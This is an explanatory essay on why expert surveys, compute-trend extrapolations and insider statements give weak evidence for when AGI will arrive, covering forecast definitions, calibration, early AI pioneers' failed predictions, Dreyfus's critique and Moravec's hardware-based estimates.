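# Why expert surveys, scaling trends and insider statements are weak evidence for the date of AGI

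## What an AGI forecast claims and what makes evidence for it strong or weak

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most or all cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, differ by decades. Most forecasters draw on three kinds of evidence. Surveys collect dates and probabilities from AI researchers and other specialists. Extrapolations extend the trend in a quantity that has grown fairly steadily, such as computing power or scores on a benchmark (a standard test for AI), to the level at which the forecaster expects AGI. Insider statements are the dates that executives and staff of AI companies give publicly, based partly on work that outsiders cannot see.

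### A date is one point on a curve

A timeline should be a probability distribution that gives, for each future year, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then. People most often quote the median, the year by which that chance reaches 50%, but it leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Omar, both have a median of 2035.

| AGI has arrived by the end of | Ruth | Omar |
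| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | under 1% | 20% |
| 2032 | 10% | 40% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 95% | 58% |
| 2060 | over 99% | 75% |

Ruth gives AGI an 85% chance of arriving between 2033 and 2040, while Omar gives it 18%. A government that needs until 2028 to set up oversight of AI could relax if it trusted Ruth, but on Omar's numbers it has a one in five chance of being late. Ruth gives a 5% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the start of 2041, and Omar gives 42%, so that outcome would seriously undermine her forecast but not his.

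*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as something that constrains our expectation of the future. By that standard, Ruth has predicted a good deal and Omar rather little, although a headline could report both forecasts as "AGI by 2035".

Survey researchers try to recover the whole curve. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, obtained three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to those three points, and averaged the curves. If a hundred people like Ruth are sure of different decades, their average is a wide curve like Omar's. A wide group forecast may therefore reflect individual doubt, disagreement among confident people, or both.

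### Which milestone, and on what conditions

A forecast must also specify the event it predicts. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Survey researchers use two other milestones, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", uses several more. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks the automation of coding at a single company, and its November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), focuses on the automation of AI research.

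| Milestone | It has arrived when | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Grace and colleagues |
| AGI | highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI |
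| Automated Coder | an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for software engineering | AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers with no AI | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project |

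Suppose that in 2031 AI does all programming and desk work better than any person, but cannot wire a house or nurse a patient. Someone who had forecast "AGI by 2031" would be right if they meant TED-AI and wrong if they meant HLMI. Under OpenAI's definition, the answer would depend on whether desk work makes up "most" economically valuable work, and on whether we measure work by wages, hours or output. Unless the forecaster fixes a definition beforehand, they and their critics can each choose the one that suits them, and nobody can score the forecast.

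The same label can have different definitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review for the research organization RAND, that an earlier survey used HLMI for machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues defined both HLMI and FAOL for a single survey, and even these are hard to tell apart in principle, since an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, yet respondents date them many decades apart. OpenAI also has more than one wording. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Money has also depended on what counts as AGI. Under a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft kept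 certain exclusive rights until AGI, and an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration that AGI had arrived.

The choice of definition makes a proportionally larger difference to a forecast when the expected date is close. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her own AGI forecasts, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. She separates three thresholds for any sector of the economy. At adequacy, machines can just barely keep the sector going without humans. At parity, removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would raise output, as it already would in chess. Automated Coder is roughly a parity milestone for one occupation, while HLMI requires something close to supremacy across the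 economy, so years could separate the two even if progress never slowed.

A capability can also exist well before it changes anything outside the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products, and its measurable effect on society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the gap for AI may well be shorter, but there could still be one.

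A forecast date can also depend on conditions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had left unclear whether its dates allowed for events such as a government slowdown. It decided that its dates would from then on describe a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A pause in AI development would not count against such a forecast, but a reader who thinks a pause likely should expect the milestone later than the published median.

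### Calibration, strength and bias

Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. A weather forecaster makes hundreds a year, but AGI will arrive at most once, and one outcome cannot show whether a 50% forecast was well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Researchers can score the same people on nearer events instead, but the RAND review warns that calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about something unprecedented. Forecasts can also be well calibrated but uninformative. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

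The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's belief in a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a prominent researcher announces that AGI will arrive before 2032. If researchers like this one would make that announcement 60% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false, out of enthusiasm or habit, the ratio is 1.2 and the announcement is very weak evidence. If they would make it only 6% of the time when the claim is false, the ratio is 10, and the same announcement, made just as sincerely, is much stronger evidence.

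Evidence with a ratio near 1 is weak, which is different from being biased. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too heavy are biased, but anyone who knows this can subtract the excess and get a good weight. Scales that vary randomly by ten kilograms in either direction are unbiased but nearly useless for a single weighing. Similarly, forecasters who reliably name a date ten years too late would be excellent guides once someone had noticed the error. Averaging many forecasts reduces scatter but not an error that all the forecasters share.

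A motive for bias, such as a financial stake in early AGI, therefore does not settle how much a forecast is worth. Judging that requires knowing how large the bias is and whether it stays constant. A forecast's weakness is also no reason to expect AGI earlier or later than the forecast date. A person who discards a weak forecast of 2030 should return to the range that seemed plausible before, which may well include 2030.

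### When experts predict well

Whether specialists' opinions deserve a high likelihood ratio depends heavily on the task. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that earlier research had paid too little attention to the task. Experts need knowledge, suitable traits and skills, and good decision strategies, but they also need a task on which competence is possible. He found good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts.

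Kahneman and Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), despite starting from opposite positions. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They agreed that reliable intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both requirements. Some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, because they have seen many sick infants and soon learn which ones had an infection.

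People who forecast the date of AGI get little feedback, which Armstrong and Sotala treat as the key issue. A researcher who predicts AGI in 2045 may have to wait until 2045 to learn whether the prediction was right. The lack of repetition looks even worse, since nobody has ever predicted a date for AGI and then seen AGI arrive. Experts also agree poorly on what they are forecasting, because they define AGI in different ways. Of the task features that Armstrong and Sotala took from this literature, the only one they considered clearly favorable was that people expect some errors.

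A more promising approach is to split the forecast into separate questions: how much computing power companies will buy, how quickly methods will improve, and what level of the two would suffice for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala encouraged this, and complained that a surprising number of predictors relied on their feelings instead. But past data exist only for the first two questions, so most of the difficulty tends to remain in the third.

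People can disagree about how regular the environment is. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political forecasting close to a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable, and cite work by Philip Tetlock in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The engineering trends in AI are fairly smooth, but progress also depends on wars, regulation and investors' moods, which are more like politics.

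Some of this has improved since 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala described AGI as a machine that no one knew how to build and found almost no empirical evidence on it. Forecasters can now predict next year's test scores and check the results. But skill at one task often doesn't carry over to another, even within a profession. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and give the example of auditors who judge accounts receivable well but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an AI researcher may be excellent at predicting which training method will work next month but have no skill at predicting the decade in which AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues note that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it. A researcher's confidence is little help in identifying which of their predictions reflect skill, because people can't reliably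 tell when their own intuitions are skilled.

A formal model would not necessarily forecast AGI better than human judgment. Kahneman and Klein accept that simple algorithms often beat human judges when cues are weak, mainly because algorithms apply the cues consistently. But they attach conditions, including a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the algorithm obsolete. AGI has no body of similar cases, and it is doubtful that it meets the other two conditions. A formal model still exposes its assumptions to criticism, which a hunch does not.

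### Steady effort and missing insights

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between predictors who expect AI to come from "grind", meaning a great deal of work and money, and those who think it needs new ideas that no one has yet had. This distinction bears on nearly every extrapolation. People forecast grind fairly well. Projected release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, and managers can estimate how long a project will take, as long as they are not directly involved in it.

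Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's examples were two famous mathematical questions, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while P versus NP is still open. A forecaster in 2012 probably had no way to tell which would be solved first, even though both problems were stated exactly. If AGI needs a new idea, nobody knows what that idea is, although the outlook would be better if any one of several ideas would be enough.

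An argument from rising computing power is a grind argument, which holds only if AGI needs more effort but no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictors often did not justify this assumption. Suppose a trend implies a 90% chance of AGI by 2035 if effort is enough, but the chance is only 20% if a new insight is needed. A forecaster who is 60% sure that effort is enough should put the overall chance at 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%, or 62%. One who is only 30% sure should put it at 41%, which moves the median past 2035, even though both accept the same trend.

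The line between insight and effort may also be shifting. If AI systems can find missing ideas with more computing time, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests they sometimes can, then insight becomes partly a matter of effort, and both forecasters should raise their figures. How much is again a matter of expert opinion.

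## The founders' predictions, 1956 to 1973

The founders of AI research made many of the first dated forecasts of human-level machines, and nearly all of their deadlines have passed. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people commonly exaggerate what some of the best-known forecasters predicted.

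### The Dartmouth proposal

AI research took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organizers were John McCarthy, a Dartmouth mathematician; Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Their funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), asked for ten men and two months to study how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The organizers thought the group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems over the summer.

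The Dartmouth organizers gave no date for human-level AI, though people sometimes accuse them of expecting to solve AI in a single summer. They were optimistic about the computers of 1955. They conceded that these machines might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but believed the major obstacle was their own inability to write programs that took full advantage of them.

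*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that the IBM 701, which Rochester helped to design, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who thought such a machine could be intelligent had to think that most of the brain's processing was waste. The paper considers this view neither obviously right nor obviously wrong by the standards of the time. It also rates the proposal as the most reliable estimate then available, because the proposers had built computers and programming tools, knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, and had broken the problem into sensible parts.

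Armstrong and his co-authors nevertheless call the proposal's predictions very wrong, because by 2014 nobody had fully accomplished any of the tasks. This seems harsh, since the proposal predicted only an advance on one of them. Language models have since learned to handle ordinary language well, but that took more than sixty years.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, was more specific. On 14 November 1957 he gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, which he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

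- A computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or in terms of them.

Simon added, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" the problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

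Simon's evidence was a handful of programs. The blog Conversable Economist reprinted his descriptions of them in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, proved theorems in logic. Others played checkers, designed small electric motors, or composed counterpoint in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

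The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*, 2007). That was 40 years after the speech, so Simon was off by a factor of four. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes that figure to Simon himself. The theorem and music predictions are harder to score because Simon did not specify what would make a theorem important, or which and how many critics had to approve of the music.

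Simon still defended his predictions in Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. He had a point about what computers would eventually do, since few people in 1957 took the idea of a computer chess champion seriously. But anyone who used his forecast to decide when to prepare for one would have been ready thirty years too early.

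Simon's best-known forecast is from 1960, though people often date it to 1965, when he republished it. He wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. These included work in rough physical surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

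Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping per hour as a person and twice as much digging, it is better at both. But if machines are scarce, their owners gain most by using them for bookkeeping and leaving the digging to people. Simon could therefore believe both that machines would be able to do every job and that many people would still have jobs. This makes his economic forecast fairly modest, but it is a much weaker defense of his technical forecast, which he stated without qualification and which was plainly wrong in 1980.

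### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Minsky was more cautious at first. In 1961 he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016, before any machine had done so, but the word "may" makes it hard to call the statement false. In 1967 he was convinced that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened between 1992 and 1997, and it did not, even allowing for the exceptions that "few" permits.

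Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Darrach also quoted him as saying that the machine would reach genius level a few months later.

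Minsky vehemently denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later told an interviewer that Darrach had made the quotation up. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to believe Minsky. Bert Raphael, a researcher on the project who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that the team had never demonstrated the robot for Darrach. The article misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It also claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

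Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are less clear. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view is from 1981. The earliest similar remark by McCarthy is from 1977, when he estimated "five to 500 years" and said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. That range runs from 1982 to 2477, so it barely narrows down the date.

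Both men may have become this cautious only after the early hopes had failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The quotation in *Life* should no longer count as a failed prediction, but Minsky's 1967 forecast still should, because he published it himself.

### Good's receding date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, made several predictions and sometimes gave a margin of error, so readers can check his uncertainty as well as his dates. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he guessed that it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop a really useful artificial brain. That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if someone succeeded within a hundred years, which he considered more likely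 than not.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a collection of scientific speculations, Good (1962) described a machine that could reach the level of "the baby Newton and better" and then design its own successor. He guessed that it would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) gave the date "c. 1994 ± 10".

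| Year of forecast | Central date | Stated range | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | 1979 | 1972 to 1989 | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | none | 16 |
| 1965 | before 2001, more likely than not | none | up to 35 |
| 1970 | 1994 | 1984 to 2004 | 24 |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's expected date moved sixteen years later, so by his own estimate the goal was eight years further away at the end of that period than at the start. Part of the change could be due to the different milestones, since a "really useful" brain sounds easier to build than an ultraintelligent one. But in 1959 he had argued that no artificial brain would be very useful until it was nearly good enough to design a better one, and that the transition between the two would be short. On that view, the milestones should be only a few years apart.

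Good's ranges were much too narrow. Counted generously, the AI systems of the 2020s are really useful artificial brains, but they came more than sixty years after 1959. To include them, Good would have needed to multiply his 20 years by more than three, instead of by one and a half. He did not say how likely the true date was to fall inside his range. If he meant one standard deviation, as scientists often do with a margin of error, then a wait of 65 years is about three standard deviations too long on the multiplicative scale he used. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss by that much in the same direction less than once in 500 forecasts. His range of 1984 to 2004 for an ultraintelligent machine was no better, because none existed by 2026, 32 years after the central date of 1994.

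Good's reasons were more careful than his dates. He thought the brain's billions of neurons counted against early success, but he expected electronic parts to become perhaps a million times as fast as neurons and thought engineers could improve on evolution, which was wasteful and blind. In the 1962 essay he argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that human forms accounted for only about a million of them, so the main difficulty would be matching a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that.

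These arguments support the possibility of a machine and address what it might cost, but none of them leads to 1978. Good introduced that date with the words "for what it is worth". In the same sentence he estimated the cost at $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or about $500 million with a range from $50 million to $5 billion, but he gave no margin for the date.

### Doubters and the survey of 1972

Most early AI papers contain no forecast of when human-level machines would arrive. Muehlhauser thinks researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, in which case the published forecasts make the field look more optimistic than it was.

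Some well-placed people had doubts. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 event, he had suggested that tasks such as recognizing patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. This resembles modern neural networks, although they run on digital hardware. At the same event, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was almost completely false because it was static. Pierce remained unconvinced. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

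In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider accepted that machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions, but he was mainly interested in the period before that, when people and computers would work together. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

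There is only one survey from the period. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022. If the middle group's answers were spread evenly across that range, the median was about 2014, roughly two decades later than the last date Good had published.

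Michie's respondents disagreed far more than the quotations from Simon and Minsky suggest. But he surveyed them after several disappointments, so their answers cannot show what the field believed in 1960. He also didn't ask how confident they were. The optimism was real, however, since more than a quarter of these specialists still expected human-level machines by 1992.

### Why the forecasts failed

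According to a later account by the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, many young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s thought that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behavior and could be found in chess as easily as anywhere else. They believed that a program that played like a master would then need only some adaptation to do other work. Deep Blue won its 1997 match by searching enormous numbers of positions on specialized hardware, and it could do nothing except play chess. So even an accurate forecast of that win would have been a poor guide to the arrival of general intelligence.

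The belief was understandable at the time. Computers already did long calculations that only highly skilled people could do, so researchers naturally assumed that tasks people find easy would be easier still to program. Those tasks often proved harder. Seeing and moving, for example, need far more computation than high-level reasoning, a pattern researchers now call Moravec's paradox. Armstrong and colleagues find no sign that anyone in 1955 had reason to think parsing English would be much harder than the mathematics computers could already do.

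Many of the early programs also worked only because their problems were small. A program can find a short proof by trying a few promising steps, but each additional step multiplies the number of possible sequences. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and a hundred billion billion of twenty. Rules of thumb reduce these numbers, but rules that are good enough for a toy problem may not be good enough for a real one. Critics later used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step toward a practical, intelligent machine.

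Machine translation ran into a similar problem. Shannon warned in 1963 that really good translation would require some understanding of what the text meant. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The government canceled its funding for machine translation projects.

How impressive these programs looked probably depended on who was judging them. In *Will the computer outwit man*, a report for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) wrote that the achievements "appear so marvelous to the layman" that sweeping projections came easily, and cautioned that the researchers had a hard time ahead. A contributor to the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Herbert Simon* recalled reading the papers behind Simon's chess prediction and laughing, "because I knew too much about chess". The recollection dates from long afterwards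 and gets the year of the speech wrong, but it fits Kahneman and Klein's finding that expertise is often narrow. Simon knew as much as anyone about programming a computer to solve problems, but that did not make him a good judge of how much a world champion knows.

The need for funding may also have influenced the forecasts. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, recalled in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". It is hard to tell how much this affected their predictions, but Simon was still defending his in 1998, when he had nothing to gain, which suggests that he believed them.

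The founders' main mistake about hardware was thinking they already had nearly enough. Minsky said in 1961 that he doubted it, but that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704. A clever enough program for the 704 may exist, but the machines that came closest to what the founders wanted used vastly more computation. In the terms of Armstrong and Sotala's earlier paper, the founders underestimated both the grind and the missing insights.

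### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND. He described a recurring pattern in which early success led to grand claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment, and he predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too. He thought good chess programs were still a long way off. He also argued that people use context to resolve ambiguous language, that they recognize objects largely through unconscious processes, and that the programs of the day worked very differently.

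Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient and judge that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. He went wrong by taking his conclusions to extremes. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", that researchers could do nothing directly toward building intelligent machines, and that in the long run they would have to think about non-digital machines. He didn't foresee that people would invent new methods for the same digital computers. By 2014 such computers could beat any human at chess, had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could produce understandable translations. Today's language models handle most of the ambiguity and context that he thought were out of reach.

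It is debatable how much credit Dreyfus deserves even for his correct predictions. When Armstrong published the analysis online as *AI prediction case study 2*, a commenter called Dreyfus a professional naysayer and compared him to a stopped clock. A program that always names the same class will be right 75% of the time if 75% of the items in a dataset belong to that class, even though it has learned nothing. Similarly, someone who answers "never" to every question about AI will be right for as long as progress is slow. A bare "no" from such a person has a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would have said it whether or not it was true.

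Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had given specific reasons that had turned out to be correct. This seems right for the 1965 paper. Other people could check his claims about ambiguity and context against the programs of the day, whatever they thought of him. But his reasons applied to particular methods and did not show how long it would take to find better ones. His paper was good evidence against Simon's twenty-year prediction, but almost no evidence about whether the right figure was forty years or two hundred.

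A careful reader at the time might have noticed the difference. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's paper to be weak but was impressed by it. He guesses that if he had been alive then and had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. He thinks that with more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he cannot know this, since he has only read Dreyfus knowing what happened next. Armstrong and colleagues are less sure that anyone could have known. They argue that people in 1965 had good reason to trust the experts over an outsider like Dreyfus, although the experts should at least have accepted that he might be partly right.

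By the early-to-mid 1970s, most AI researchers had recognized how hard the problem was. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, and the American defense research agency DARPA reduced its funding around the same time. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as possible within a few decades. Muehlhauser knew of only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, and all three relied on the growth of computing power.

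## Predictions from computer speed, 1988 to 1999

Hans Moravec, by then a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made two of those three forecasts, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. Most of their colleagues had stopped naming dates, even though AI was booming again by the early 1980s. The boom was in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. One, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

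Muehlhauser read magazine articles from the time and found that little of the excitement was about human-level AI. Senior researchers remembered the 1960s and feared another disappointment, so they introduced the phrase "AI winter" as a warning at a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom. The later collapse of the expert-systems business was therefore a commercial failure, and it is little evidence of how well people forecast AGI.

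Dated forecasts became common again in the 1990s. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 or regularly corresponded with people on them. The best-known forecasts of the decade relied on rising computer speed, and Moravec had worked out that argument in the most detail.

### Moravec's calculation

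*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions per second. This equals 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

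The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If all nervous tissue does about as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, a computer would need 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, to match the brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which had roughly equaled Kasparov, used special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have seemed about as plausible, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

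Moravec expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Using data on 150 machines, he plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900. The amount had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he estimated that a typical personal computer was at least a million times too slow. A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

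| Doubling time | Time for 20 doublings | Brain-equivalent personal computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 20 years | 2019 |
| 18 months | 30 years | 2029 |
| 24 months | 40 years | 2039 |

Moravec allowed 30 to 40 years in the article, although the 1998 paper had put the hardware in home computers "before 2030".

The estimate for the brain could be badly wrong without changing the date much. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg counted connections between groups of brain cells instead, and got a figure a hundred times higher. At 18 months per doubling, that adds only ten years. This tolerance for error makes the method attractive, and modern forecasts that compare the brain with training compute share it, but it holds only while computing prices keep falling at a steady rate.

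Moravec's dates had changed considerably by then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in 1974 he had thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could assemble enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, he thought it would take about 20 years, with an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories. When neither project looked likely, he based his predictions on the price of ordinary computers instead.

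Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) opens with his belief that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1988), or by 2038. The publisher's description, on LibraryThing's page for the book, puts human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028. *Rise of the Robots* moved the date for a human-level robot to 2040. Moravec's expected date therefore moved much less after 1988 than it had before.

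### Whether intelligence follows hardware

Moravec's calculation predicts when sufficiently powerful computers would become affordable to researchers. To get a date for human-level AI, he also had to assume that researchers would find the right programs soon afterward.

Moravec had some evidence for this. Robot vision programs running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. He also had an explanation for the slow progress of the preceding decades. Computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers moved from the largest machines to ever cheaper ones, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. After 1990 it doubled every year, and programs soon began to recognize speech and steer cars across the country.

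Moravec had believed in the importance of raw computing power to AI since his student days at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he compared AI to early aviation and wrote, "With enough power anything will fly." His adviser, John McCarthy, had disagreed in his notes on an earlier draft, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec wanted.

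The economist Robin Hanson raised two objections in 1998. The first was that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for full AI in year 20, while ten researchers with $10 million machines would have it in year 14. He doubted that ten people could get through all the necessary trial and error in that time. His answer was sensible, but it implies that human effort can also limit progress, in which case the price of computing alone does not determine the date.

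Hanson's second objection was that Moravec had drawn his examples from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they expected computing power to limit progress there. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster machines to solve them. Moravec still called computing power "the pacing factor for AI".

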